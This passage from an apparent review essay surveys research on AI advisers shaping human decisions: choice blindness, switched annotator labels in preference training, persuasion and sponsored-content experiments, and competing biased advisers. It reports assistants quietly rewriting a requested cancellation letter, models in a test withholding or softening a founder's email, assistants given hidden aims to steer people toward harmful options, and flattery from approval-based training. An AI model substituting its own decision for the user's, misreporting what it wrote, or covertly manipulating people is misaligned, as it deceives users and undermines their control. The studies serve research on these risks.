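No AI has to seek power for this to happen. Each one might do exactly what its user asked, while competition moves the system away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction. It differs from capture, in which outcomes follow a particular agent's aims.

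Governments, markets and public opinion can keep each other in check, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between them can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence both governments and public attitudes. Using one system to repair another can also create a new weakness. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Governments did eventually restrict tobacco, so this shows that the checks could fail, but not that they will.

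Another objection is that earlier machines usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues respond that those machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to other work, whereas AI could compete with people in almost all mental work. Their argument therefore depends on how much work AI eventually takes over. If employers still need people for many jobs, the state will still need those workers' taxes and cooperation.

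People might also notice what is happening and agree on limits. The two investment firms could keep their checks if a regulator required both to. Limiting a whole economy this way would take governments that still act for their citizens, and probably agreement between competing countries. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

They describe a mechanism but don't measure how far it has gone. They propose tracking, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. That share could understate AI's influence, because people may make the formal decision but mostly choose what an AI proposed, as the developers of Atria Dawn did with their methods.

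## Do people notice when a decision is not their own?

The simplest way to find out who made a decision is to ask the person who signed off on it, but her answer is unreliable if she can't tell whether the decision was her own. In experiments since 2005, people have rejected an option, accepted it moments later as their own choice, and explained why they had chosen it.

A person can be wrong about her own decision in several ways. She may not notice that she has received something other than what she chose. She may later come to accept it as her own choice, so that she would want to keep it even if she learned of the switch. Even without a switch, she may overestimate her part in the decision because an adviser did most of the deciding before she became involved. Evidence that people make one of these mistakes is not necessarily evidence that they make the others.

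### The switched photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table. On some trials, the experimenter then asked why the participant had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a hidden card and a conjuring trick to hand over the face the participant had turned down.

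Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Adding every switch they identified in interviews afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. People given unlimited time to choose noticed more, but still missed most of the switches.

Participants' explanations for choices they had not made were as long, detailed and confident as their explanations for real ones. Some fit only the photograph they were now holding, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had chosen a blonde woman. Others fit only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice if someone switched the photographs in an experiment like this one.

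*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this work as a continuation of a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Their explanations left out the effect of position, but the experiment couldn't show which people had explained their choice wrongly. With the switched photographs, researchers could catch a particular person explaining a choice she had not made, though that doesn't mean she also invents the reasons for her real choices.

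Later experiments used things people might care about more. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic involving food and drink, describes how researchers let supermarket customers taste two jams from double-ended jars. They then turned the jars over to switch the jams and offered each customer a second taste of her supposed favourite. According to Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), people detected no more than a third of such switches of taste or smell. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a questionnaire on moral and political issues that secretly reversed some of their answers. People noticed between a third and a half of the reversals at the time, and some argued for the opposite of the view they had just expressed.

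### Did they really not notice?

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that some participants noticed the switch but were too polite to accuse the experimenter of a mistake. The interviewers asked increasingly specific questions, then revealed the trick and let participants who now thought they had noticed something pick out the suspicious photographs.

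*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that this answer is incomplete. The researchers had 64 people choose between pictures on a computer, which then showed them the wrong picture as their choice on eight of 30 trials. Participants reported a little over half of the switches at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to find the switched pairs on a sheet showing all the pairs. Participants identified 135 of the 206 switches they hadn't reported (about 66%). Their pupils had also widened more, a sign of surprise, when the wrong picture appeared, even when they said nothing about it. Many explained that they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

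However, most of this evidence comes from colour photographs of varied scenes. With black-and-white faces like those in the original experiment, participants later identified only 29% of the switches they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues argue that strangers' faces are hard to remember, so a memory test will miss some switches that people had noticed. But some of the correct identifications were presumably guesses. Participants also saw more switches than in the original experiment, which gave them more chances to become suspicious. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not fully apply to a conjuring trick performed by a person.

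Another objection is that people had no strong preference to begin with. If two faces seem about equally attractive, accepting the other one may be a change of mind rather than a failure to notice. In Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to report a switch when they had felt sure of their choice. Grassi and colleagues also cite a study in which children noticed about 85% of switches between familiar chocolate brands, and another in which people caught nearly all changes to their answers about their own rule-breaking, such as cheating in an exam. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that making the choice more relevant to participants did not make them more likely to notice a switch. The chance of winning a €50 voucher did not make people more likely to notice either, in Grassi and colleagues' first experiment.

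*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes the basic result as widely replicated, including for consumer choices, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms. But how often people object varies greatly with what they are choosing and how the switch happens. The 13% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often someone would notice if an adviser changed a decision she cared about.

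Whether a person objects to a decision affects the outcome more than whether she notices that it is not her own. A patient who sees the wrong procedure on a consent form, assumes she misremembered the conversation and signs will still have the wrong procedure. A simple question such as "Is this what you asked for?" might be enough to make a patient who noticed the difference say so.

### Coming to prefer the switched option

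People often like an option more after choosing it and like the rejected one less, as *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* points out. If believing they chose an option is enough to produce this effect, people who don't notice that their choice was switched for another option may come to prefer the one they were given.

Several experiments suggest that people who mistake a switched choice for their own later come to favor it. People who accepted a switched face tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again, and reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they said they would vote. In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues reported that changes in political attitudes were still present a week later. The shift was larger among people who had also given arguments for the altered answer, so explaining a choice may make it feel more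 like one's own.

Grassi and colleagues attribute such shifts to ordinary changes of mind combined with fading memory, and cite other studies that cast doubt on them. A week is also not very long. But if the effect is real, an adviser could switch a client's choice, ask her to give reasons for it, and leave her sincerely supporting the result. Asking her later what she wanted would not reveal the switch.

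### When the choices train an AI

Companies train language models partly on people's choices. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, paid annotators read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A program called a *reward model* learns from these choices to score new answers, and the company then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the switching trick on 50 online annotators, who each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of these choices, the next page showed only the answer the annotator had rejected, presented it as the one she had selected, and asked her to explain why it was better. Annotators did not object to 91% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

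One annotator picked an answer that cited the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the "morning star." She then saw the answer she had rejected, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% figure depends partly on how Wu defined detection. An annotator had to say explicitly that she had not chosen the answer on the screen, so criticising the answer did not count. When asked afterwards, some people who had never objected also described the switching, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of it. Wu argues that this doesn't matter in practice, because annotation companies collect choices and not private suspicions.

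The experiment shows that an annotator would be unlikely to object if somebody reversed her choice, at least when she could see only one answer. It does not show that 91% of the data used to train AI systems is wrong, because normally nobody reverses an annotator's choice. But datasets do sometimes record the wrong answer as the preferred one. Wu mentions a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ratings. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, and people found the error only by inspecting the data by hand months after its release.

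Many of the original choices may also have been close to arbitrary. Wu's annotators agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

To see how much damage reversed choices could do, Wu trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. The average difference between the scores of better and worse answers fell by half when 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model, and when 33% were reversed for a larger one. Accuracy, the usual measure of how often a model prefers the right answer, showed little of the damage. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed.

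When half of the labels were reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of many answers was no better than choosing one at random. The scores still rose with more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have thought quality was improving. Reversing labels on close calls did much more harm than reversing them on clear cases, which is concerning because people seem less likely to object to a switch when they were unsure of their choice.

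Replacing the annotators with language models would not necessarily solve the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. But when the models gave only their choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 52% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. When Wu instead described their choices correctly but pressed them to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

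### The letter that did something else

The annotators could not see the answer they had originally picked. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), most people sent something they had not asked for, even though they could read exactly what they were about to send.

Yang recruited 360 Americans to manage an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up. Each participant worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending the company to other investors, then sent it. The company's lead investor then pulled out. All the participants chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement saying why, and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment. Yang had scripted the assistant's responses, which differed between groups.

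In one group of 60, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it. The whole letter appeared in the chat, but nothing marked the change. Participants could send it, ask for changes or hold it back, but they could not edit it themselves. The assistant corrected the letter if they said it should announce their exit, but if they asked only for a different tone, it polished the wording and left the suspension in place.

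The table compares this group with two others.

| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| First questioned the decision, citing the participant's earlier reasons | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Wrote a suspension instead | 12% | 75% | 13% |

Participants who got the wrong letter were no more likely than those who got the right one to think that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind. When the assistant resisted openly, more people sent nothing, but everyone who did send a letter sent the one they had asked for.

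Of the 45 people who sent the suspension, 34 said afterwards that suspending was what they finally wanted, and 11 said they wanted to cancel. These answers alone don't show that the 34 had adopted the assistant's decision or that the 11 had failed to notice it, because mismatches between what people sent and what they said they wanted were also common when the assistant simply obeyed. Of the 60 people whose assistant obeyed, 26 said at the end that they wanted to suspend. Only seven of the 60 had sent nothing, so at least 19 had sent a cancellation and then said they wanted a suspension.

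The comparison between groups is more informative. The wrong letter raised the share of people who ended up wanting to suspend from 43% to 70%, so it probably changed some minds. Yang didn't measure whether participants noticed the change before sending the letter, and asked them what they wanted only afterwards. Some may have skimmed the letter, thought a suspension was close enough to what they wanted, or found it a better idea. They might have read more carefully with real money at stake.

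Real models sometimes make this kind of substitution without being scripted to. In a separate test, Yang had six models help a simulated company founder prepare to sell shares to the public over ten rounds of conversation. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 90 runs, the models wrote the right email nine times, withheld it 45 times, and wrote an email saying the sale was only paused or delayed 36 times. The test used a single constructed scenario, so it is weak evidence of how often models do this in ordinary use.

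### Opinions in someone else's words

An AI can also change what a person communicates without changing her basic decision. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in Britain to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote its own version of each paragraph, based on the writer's rating of the proposal, her notes or her full text. The researchers asked the writer to edit the AI's version until it reflected her opinion.

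Writers changed the AI's text 23% of the time, usually only slightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own words did.

Other people read the paragraphs without knowing who had written them. On 100-point scales, they rated writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when reading the AI versions. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make their views look more extreme. In a second study, warning writers about such effects did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it.

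This looks more like endorsement than choice blindness, since writers had both versions and often chose the AI's. Röttger and colleagues think ignorance probably doesn't explain this, because the warnings had no effect. But a writer can't learn from a general warning how her own paragraph will come across, and she may be unable to see a shift of a few points. Some of the shift may have been a correction, if people write more timidly than they feel.

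Writers may also accept an AI's more extreme version of their position because it seems clearer and more confident. This can happen even when the AI isn't trying to persuade anyone. When the researchers selected AI versions that stayed closer to the writer's original position, they cut the added extremeness by about half. But those versions seemed less clear and confident, and the share of writers who preferred the AI version to their own text fell from 59% to 49%. A company that gives its users what they prefer would therefore have little reason to offer the more faithful version.

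### Feeling in charge of the hiring

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI at work. Nearly all felt they controlled their hiring decisions. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" But AI systems had often helped define what the job required, drafted interview questions and scoring guides, and summarised what candidates said. One recruiter put AI summaries of interviews into files for hiring managers, who could check them against full transcripts but rarely did.

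Another recruiter said she could "almost blindly" pass along the 15% of applicants that her AI system had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the system did only what she told it. But someone can be responsible for a decision without determining it, as a minister is when she signs whatever her department proposes.

The psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley argued in 1999 that people feel they caused something if they thought of it just beforehand and see no other obvious cause. In their experiment, people who heard the name of a picture shortly before a cursor stopped on it tended to feel that they had meant to stop it there, even when someone else had steered it. A recruiter who asks for a scoring guide and gets one a few seconds later has also thought of the result just beforehand, so she may feel that the guide is more her own work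 than it is.

People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it by making the wrong movement. How people act can therefore affect whether a choice feels like their own, even when they get what they wanted.

The interviews show where AI entered the recruiters' work, but not how much it affected who got the job. A recruiter might have written almost the same scoring guide herself, or changed a poor one without mentioning it. The researchers relied on what recruiters remembered and were willing to tell them, and three recruiters withheld details because of company policy. To find out how much the recruiters were overestimating their own part, researchers would have to give the same applicants to some recruiters using their own criteria and others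 using the AI's, and compare whom they hired.

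## How far do AI advisers already move people's decisions?

An AI's scoring guide may change whom a recruiter hires even if the AI favours nobody in particular. Capture would also require the AI to have a bias of its own, so it matters where that bias could come from and how far people follow the AI's advice.

### Where a bias could come from

Developers have a commercial motive to slant their models' advice, because language models are expensive to run and their use has grown faster than revenue. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) says that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, although the companies had earlier called advertising there a "last resort". A labelled advert beside an answer need not affect the answer, but the same model could choose which products to mention and how to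 describe them. A developer could also promote its political views by deciding which positions its model will argue for. These motives and opportunities don't show that any company has slanted its assistant's advice.

Training that rewards approval could also bias a model, because the people whose choices train it may prefer answers that agree with them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave it up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over the user's judgement, for example by asking it what to do. Picking the highest-scoring answers had little effect on how often this happened, so the reward model neither strongly encouraged such takeovers nor did much to discourage them.

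Experiments that Rauba and colleagues cite suggest that training can also produce aims by accident. Flattery is a milder example, since a developer can produce it just by rewarding answers that people approve of. An accidental aim may be harder to find than a commercial one, because no contract or instruction records it.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

Researchers can measure how far people follow a biased adviser by biasing the adviser themselves. Sabour, Liu and colleagues did this with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). Each person considered three imaginary situations, involving either purchases or emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant.

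One group of participants had an assistant that tried to help them. A second group's assistant had a hidden instruction to promote a harmful option, and a third group's had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics to use.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option (financial) | Switched to a harmful option (emotional) | Switched to the best option (financial) | Switched to the best option (emotional) |
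|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The tactics made no difference to how often people switched to a harmful option. More than three-quarters of the people with a manipulative assistant found it helpful. In the financial situations, 13% of them mentioned signs of ulterior motives without being asked when the assistant lacked the tactics, and 29% did when it had them.

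Sabour and colleagues suggest that people discount an AI's advice more in emotional matters, where they trust their intuition. The figures support this only weakly, because people made fewer harmful switches in emotional situations even with the neutral assistant. The hidden aim added about 30 percentage points in emotional situations and 33 in financial ones, or about 27 using the slightly different financial figures in the paper's abstract. The situations were also imaginary, so nobody bore the consequences of following bad advice.

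Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose one to keep. A computer had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models. People who noticed bias named the books they thought were being promoted. The detection score in the table is the share of those books that really were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

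| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Showing the sponsored books first in the chat made no significant difference compared with the search page, but having the chatbot argue for them did. It persuaded a net half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book. The warning and labels didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Hiding its intent reduced its influence by about half, so a chatbot designed to escape notice may persuade fewer people.

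The sponsored books were chosen at random, so a different selection would have led people to different books. By that measure, the chatbot captured many of these choices, though each person made only one.

The choice may not have mattered much to participants, though. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar for the book they had just picked, only 30% to 39% of each group kept it. The differences between groups were not significant, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest in the books it promoted. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, and people with so little at stake have little reason to resist a suggestion. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of the people the chatbot had tried to persuade gave up their book for the dollar.

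### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An assistant can also influence people's opinions while helping them write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and were more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

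*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 people. In one, people wrote about standardised tests in schools while an AI suggested phrases in favour of the tests. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

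In the other experiment, the researchers asked for people's opinions weeks beforehand. They told some people, before or just after the writing task, that the assistant was biased. Neither warning reduced the shift. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and had not influenced them.

The experiments don't show why opinions moved. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) suggests how the second could happen. It found that reading and judging the AI's suggestions had become a central part of writing and left less room for coming up with ideas. The evidence came from interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers still felt fully in control because they could edit anything, though they were like the voter who can reject the superintendent's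 budget but does not propose one.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The table shows how much further their agreement moved than that of people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

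| Persuader | Effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they studied the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place.

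The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell which claims were false. Like the officials in Wagner's account of environmental rules, these people received more material than they could check.

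In the fourth experiment, people chatted with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, although it also persuaded slightly more people to give something.

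In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the policies again. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. The follow-up still suggests that a single conversation with an AI changes opinions only a little in the long run. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the researchers did not test this.

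### Conversations in ordinary use

Outside experiments, nobody has given the assistant a known aim, so researchers have to look for signs of influence. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, over one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks:

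- that the user would come away with false beliefs
- that she was leaving moral judgements to the AI
- that she was leaving to the AI actions that ought to reflect her own values, such as what to write to a partner.

Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software.

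They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and sometimes acted on them. In 0.018%, users had done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message the AI had drafted, and regretted it. A common complaint was "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because the researchers saw each conversation separately and would have missed anyone who regretted the advice but didn't come back to say so.

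The ratings are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them said they regretted it. A developer would therefore learn from such ratings about the harms users noticed, but training on them could reward harms they missed. Risky conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kind of people leaving ratings had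 changed.

Much of this is not capture, because the AI most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought. If a user suspected that her colleagues were plotting against her, the AI might tell her she was right, but the idea was hers. She may suffer a large agency loss even though the outcome follows her own fears and not any aim of the AI's. It looks more like capture when users asked what to do, received a complete script and sent it unchanged. Even in those cases, the study doesn't show whether the AI's advice pushed different users in the same direction.

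### From one choice to many

People do not always follow an AI's advice, and when the AI does influence what they do, the outcome does not always change. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, people who were confident in their own skills often turned down sound advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their writing after feedback from assistants that ranged from objective to very flattering. Those with the objective assistant added about 15 words on average and the others added 7 to 9, but the finished texts did not differ detectably in quality.

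Most of the decisions in the experiments were also small. A ten-minute chat that leads someone to give away 21p more might not lead her to change her will. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger attention that a campaign or a charity can rarely count on. But people who ask an AI about a divorce or an illness have chosen to consult it, and may listen more closely than paid participants.

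The best evidence of a lasting effect concerns whom people choose to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. In these experiments, talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a human. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

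This changed whom people wanted to consult but not what they decided. Still, someone who talks to fewer people has fewer chances to hear that her adviser is wrong. These experiments show that an AI can often change which book a person picks, what she writes or how much she gives on a single occasion. None of them followed an adviser with one aim through a series of connected decisions, such as those that make up a career. To control the direction of those decisions, an AI would have to keep influencing her after she had seen how its earlier advice turned out.

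## Can competing advisers keep a decision maker informed?

The prosecutor who doubled the conviction rate had no opponent. In a real trial, a defence lawyer would look for the evidence he left out. Someone who relies on an AI adviser can also ask a second one, which may benefit from revealing what the first has hidden.

### Why rivals expose each other

In the earlier example, a trusting buyer overvalued a house with ten features because the seller showed her only three good ones. Suppose a second seller, who wants her to buy a different house, can also prove facts about this one. If both can show as many features as they like, the first seller shows every good feature and the second shows every bad one. The buyer sees all ten and values the house correctly, even though she takes everything at face value.

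Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a decision maker can be quite naive and still decide as well as if she knew everything. This requires that whenever she is about to make a mistake, some adviser knows the truth, would prefer the right decision and can prove the facts that support it.

She does much worse if each seller can show only three features. About 89% of houses have at least three good features and at least three bad ones. In those cases she sees three of each and values the house at the average of £300,000, whether it is worth £260,000 or £340,000. The rivalry stops the first seller from inflating the price, but she learns almost nothing about the house.

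Rivals may also look harder for evidence. In 1999, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained why an organisation might hire two advocates instead of one impartial investigator. Suppose a council could widen a road, close it to cars or leave it alone. It cannot see how hard an investigator works, so it pays him only if his findings lead to a change. Once he has found a good reason to widen the road, he has no incentive to look for reasons to close it, because evidence on both sides would cancel out and the road would stay as it is. If the council pays one person to argue for widening and another to argue for closing, both keep looking. Each may hide evidence that hurts his case, and the council will then learn of it only if the other finds it.

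### When a second opinion adds information

Advisers often cannot prove what they know. The mayor's engineer, who always wants the flood wall 10 centimetres too high, could give her only a rough idea of the right height. In 2001, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan asked whether a decision maker like her should consult a second expert who speaks after hearing the first. If both experts want a higher wall than she does, hearing both is no better than hearing only the less biased one, because the second has no reason to correct the first one's exaggeration. If one wants a higher wall and the other a lower one, hearing both helps, and she may learn the exact height if they can reply to each other.

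Two engineers with the same bias can still be useful if they report at the same moment. Suppose a wall should be 0.4 metres high, both engineers want 0.5, and the mayor builds to the lower of the two heights they report. If one engineer tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the mayor ignores the higher number, so both can tell the truth. But if they talk beforehand, they can agree to say 0.5, and the mayor then builds the wall 10 centimetres too high.

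Advice can be even better when the decision has more than one part. Suppose the mayor must choose the height and length of the wall. The engineer wants it too high but agrees with her about the length, while a contractor wants it too long but agrees with her about the height. She can ask the engineer about the length and the contractor about the height, and neither has a reason to lie. Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that a similar approach works for almost any two biases, however large, unless they point in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions. His setting is idealised, though, and the mayor has to know the direction of each adviser's bias.

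In 2017, Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica found that adding persuaders cannot make the outcome less informative if each can always add evidence to whatever the others reveal. In the example of the judge, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminated 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. A defence lawyer who can also order tests needs only one that conclusively identifies a guilty person. Each of the other 59 is then slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, so the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor would respond with further tests. As long as the judge is unsure about anyone, one of the lawyers can gain by adding evidence, so they stop only when she knows exactly who is guilty.

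However, the lawyers have to take each other into account. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each lawyer designs his evidence as if the judge would hear nobody else. Suppose 60 of 90 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor presents nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer proves that 30 of the defendants are guilty. Half of the remaining 60 are guilty, and the judge acquits them all because she acquits when the odds are even. She is right about 60 of the 90 defendants, as many as if she had heard neither lawyer. Someone who asks two AI systems the same question may be in the judge's position if neither developer considered what the other's system would say.

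### A market of biased advisers

Collina and colleagues then ask how well a person does when her advisers do respond to each other. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' aims comes close to her own. Let *u* be what a decision is worth to her in a given situation, and let *U*₁ to *U*ₖ be what it is worth to each of *k* advisers. There must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and all adding up to one, and a constant *c*, such that

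|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

for every decision and every situation. The number ε is the largest disagreement that remains after averaging. Mathematicians would say that her aims lie approximately in the *convex hull* of the advisers' aims. No single adviser has to be close to her, and nobody has to know the weights.

The paper's example is a doctor who consults several medical AIs. Each AI gives weight to patients' recovery but also favours its own company's drugs. Suppose there are three companies, each with one AI and one drug. The doctor's values for the drugs run from 0 to 100, and each AI uses those values but adds 30 points to its own company's drug. Averaging the three AIs' values gives every drug a bonus of 10 points. An equal bonus doesn't change how the drugs rank, so the average agrees with the doctor and ε is zero.

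The bonuses no longer cancel if physiotherapy is also an option, because no AI adds a bonus to it. The doctor might then choose a drug when physiotherapy would have been up to 10 points better. More companies would shrink this gap, because each drug's share of the bonus would be smaller. But if every AI favours drugs of all kinds over other treatment, averaging won't remove the bias, however many AIs she consults. The table shows the most she can lose, compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser.

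| What each AI adds 30 points to | Only drugs available | Physiotherapy also available, 3 AIs | Physiotherapy also available, 10 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own company's drug | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Any drug | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The proof considers an *equilibrium*, where no AI can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose one of the AIs started advising the doctor exactly as a perfectly aligned adviser would. She would then learn the best treatment, whichever AI had switched. No AI would gain from this outcome, so the weighted average of their payoffs wouldn't rise. Apart from the constant, that average is the doctor's own payoff, so she wouldn't gain either and must already be doing as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. When the average only approximates her aims, she can lose up to 2ε.

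Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result. The first requires that the doctor knows how each AI behaves, questions them all in the best possible way and draws correct conclusions. It also requires that a single aligned adviser could lead her to the treatment that is best given everything she and the AIs know.

The second version requires less of her. She reports her honest estimate of each treatment's value at every step, and at the end she is more likely to choose treatments that look better but doesn't always choose the best. However, this version also assumes that her information and the AIs' overlap, so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. This would be true if both came from imprecise readings of the same test. With four treatments, it takes more than 100 trillion rounds of conversation before the theorem guarantees, with 90% probability, that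 the error in her estimates is below a tenth of the scale, though real conversations might need far fewer.

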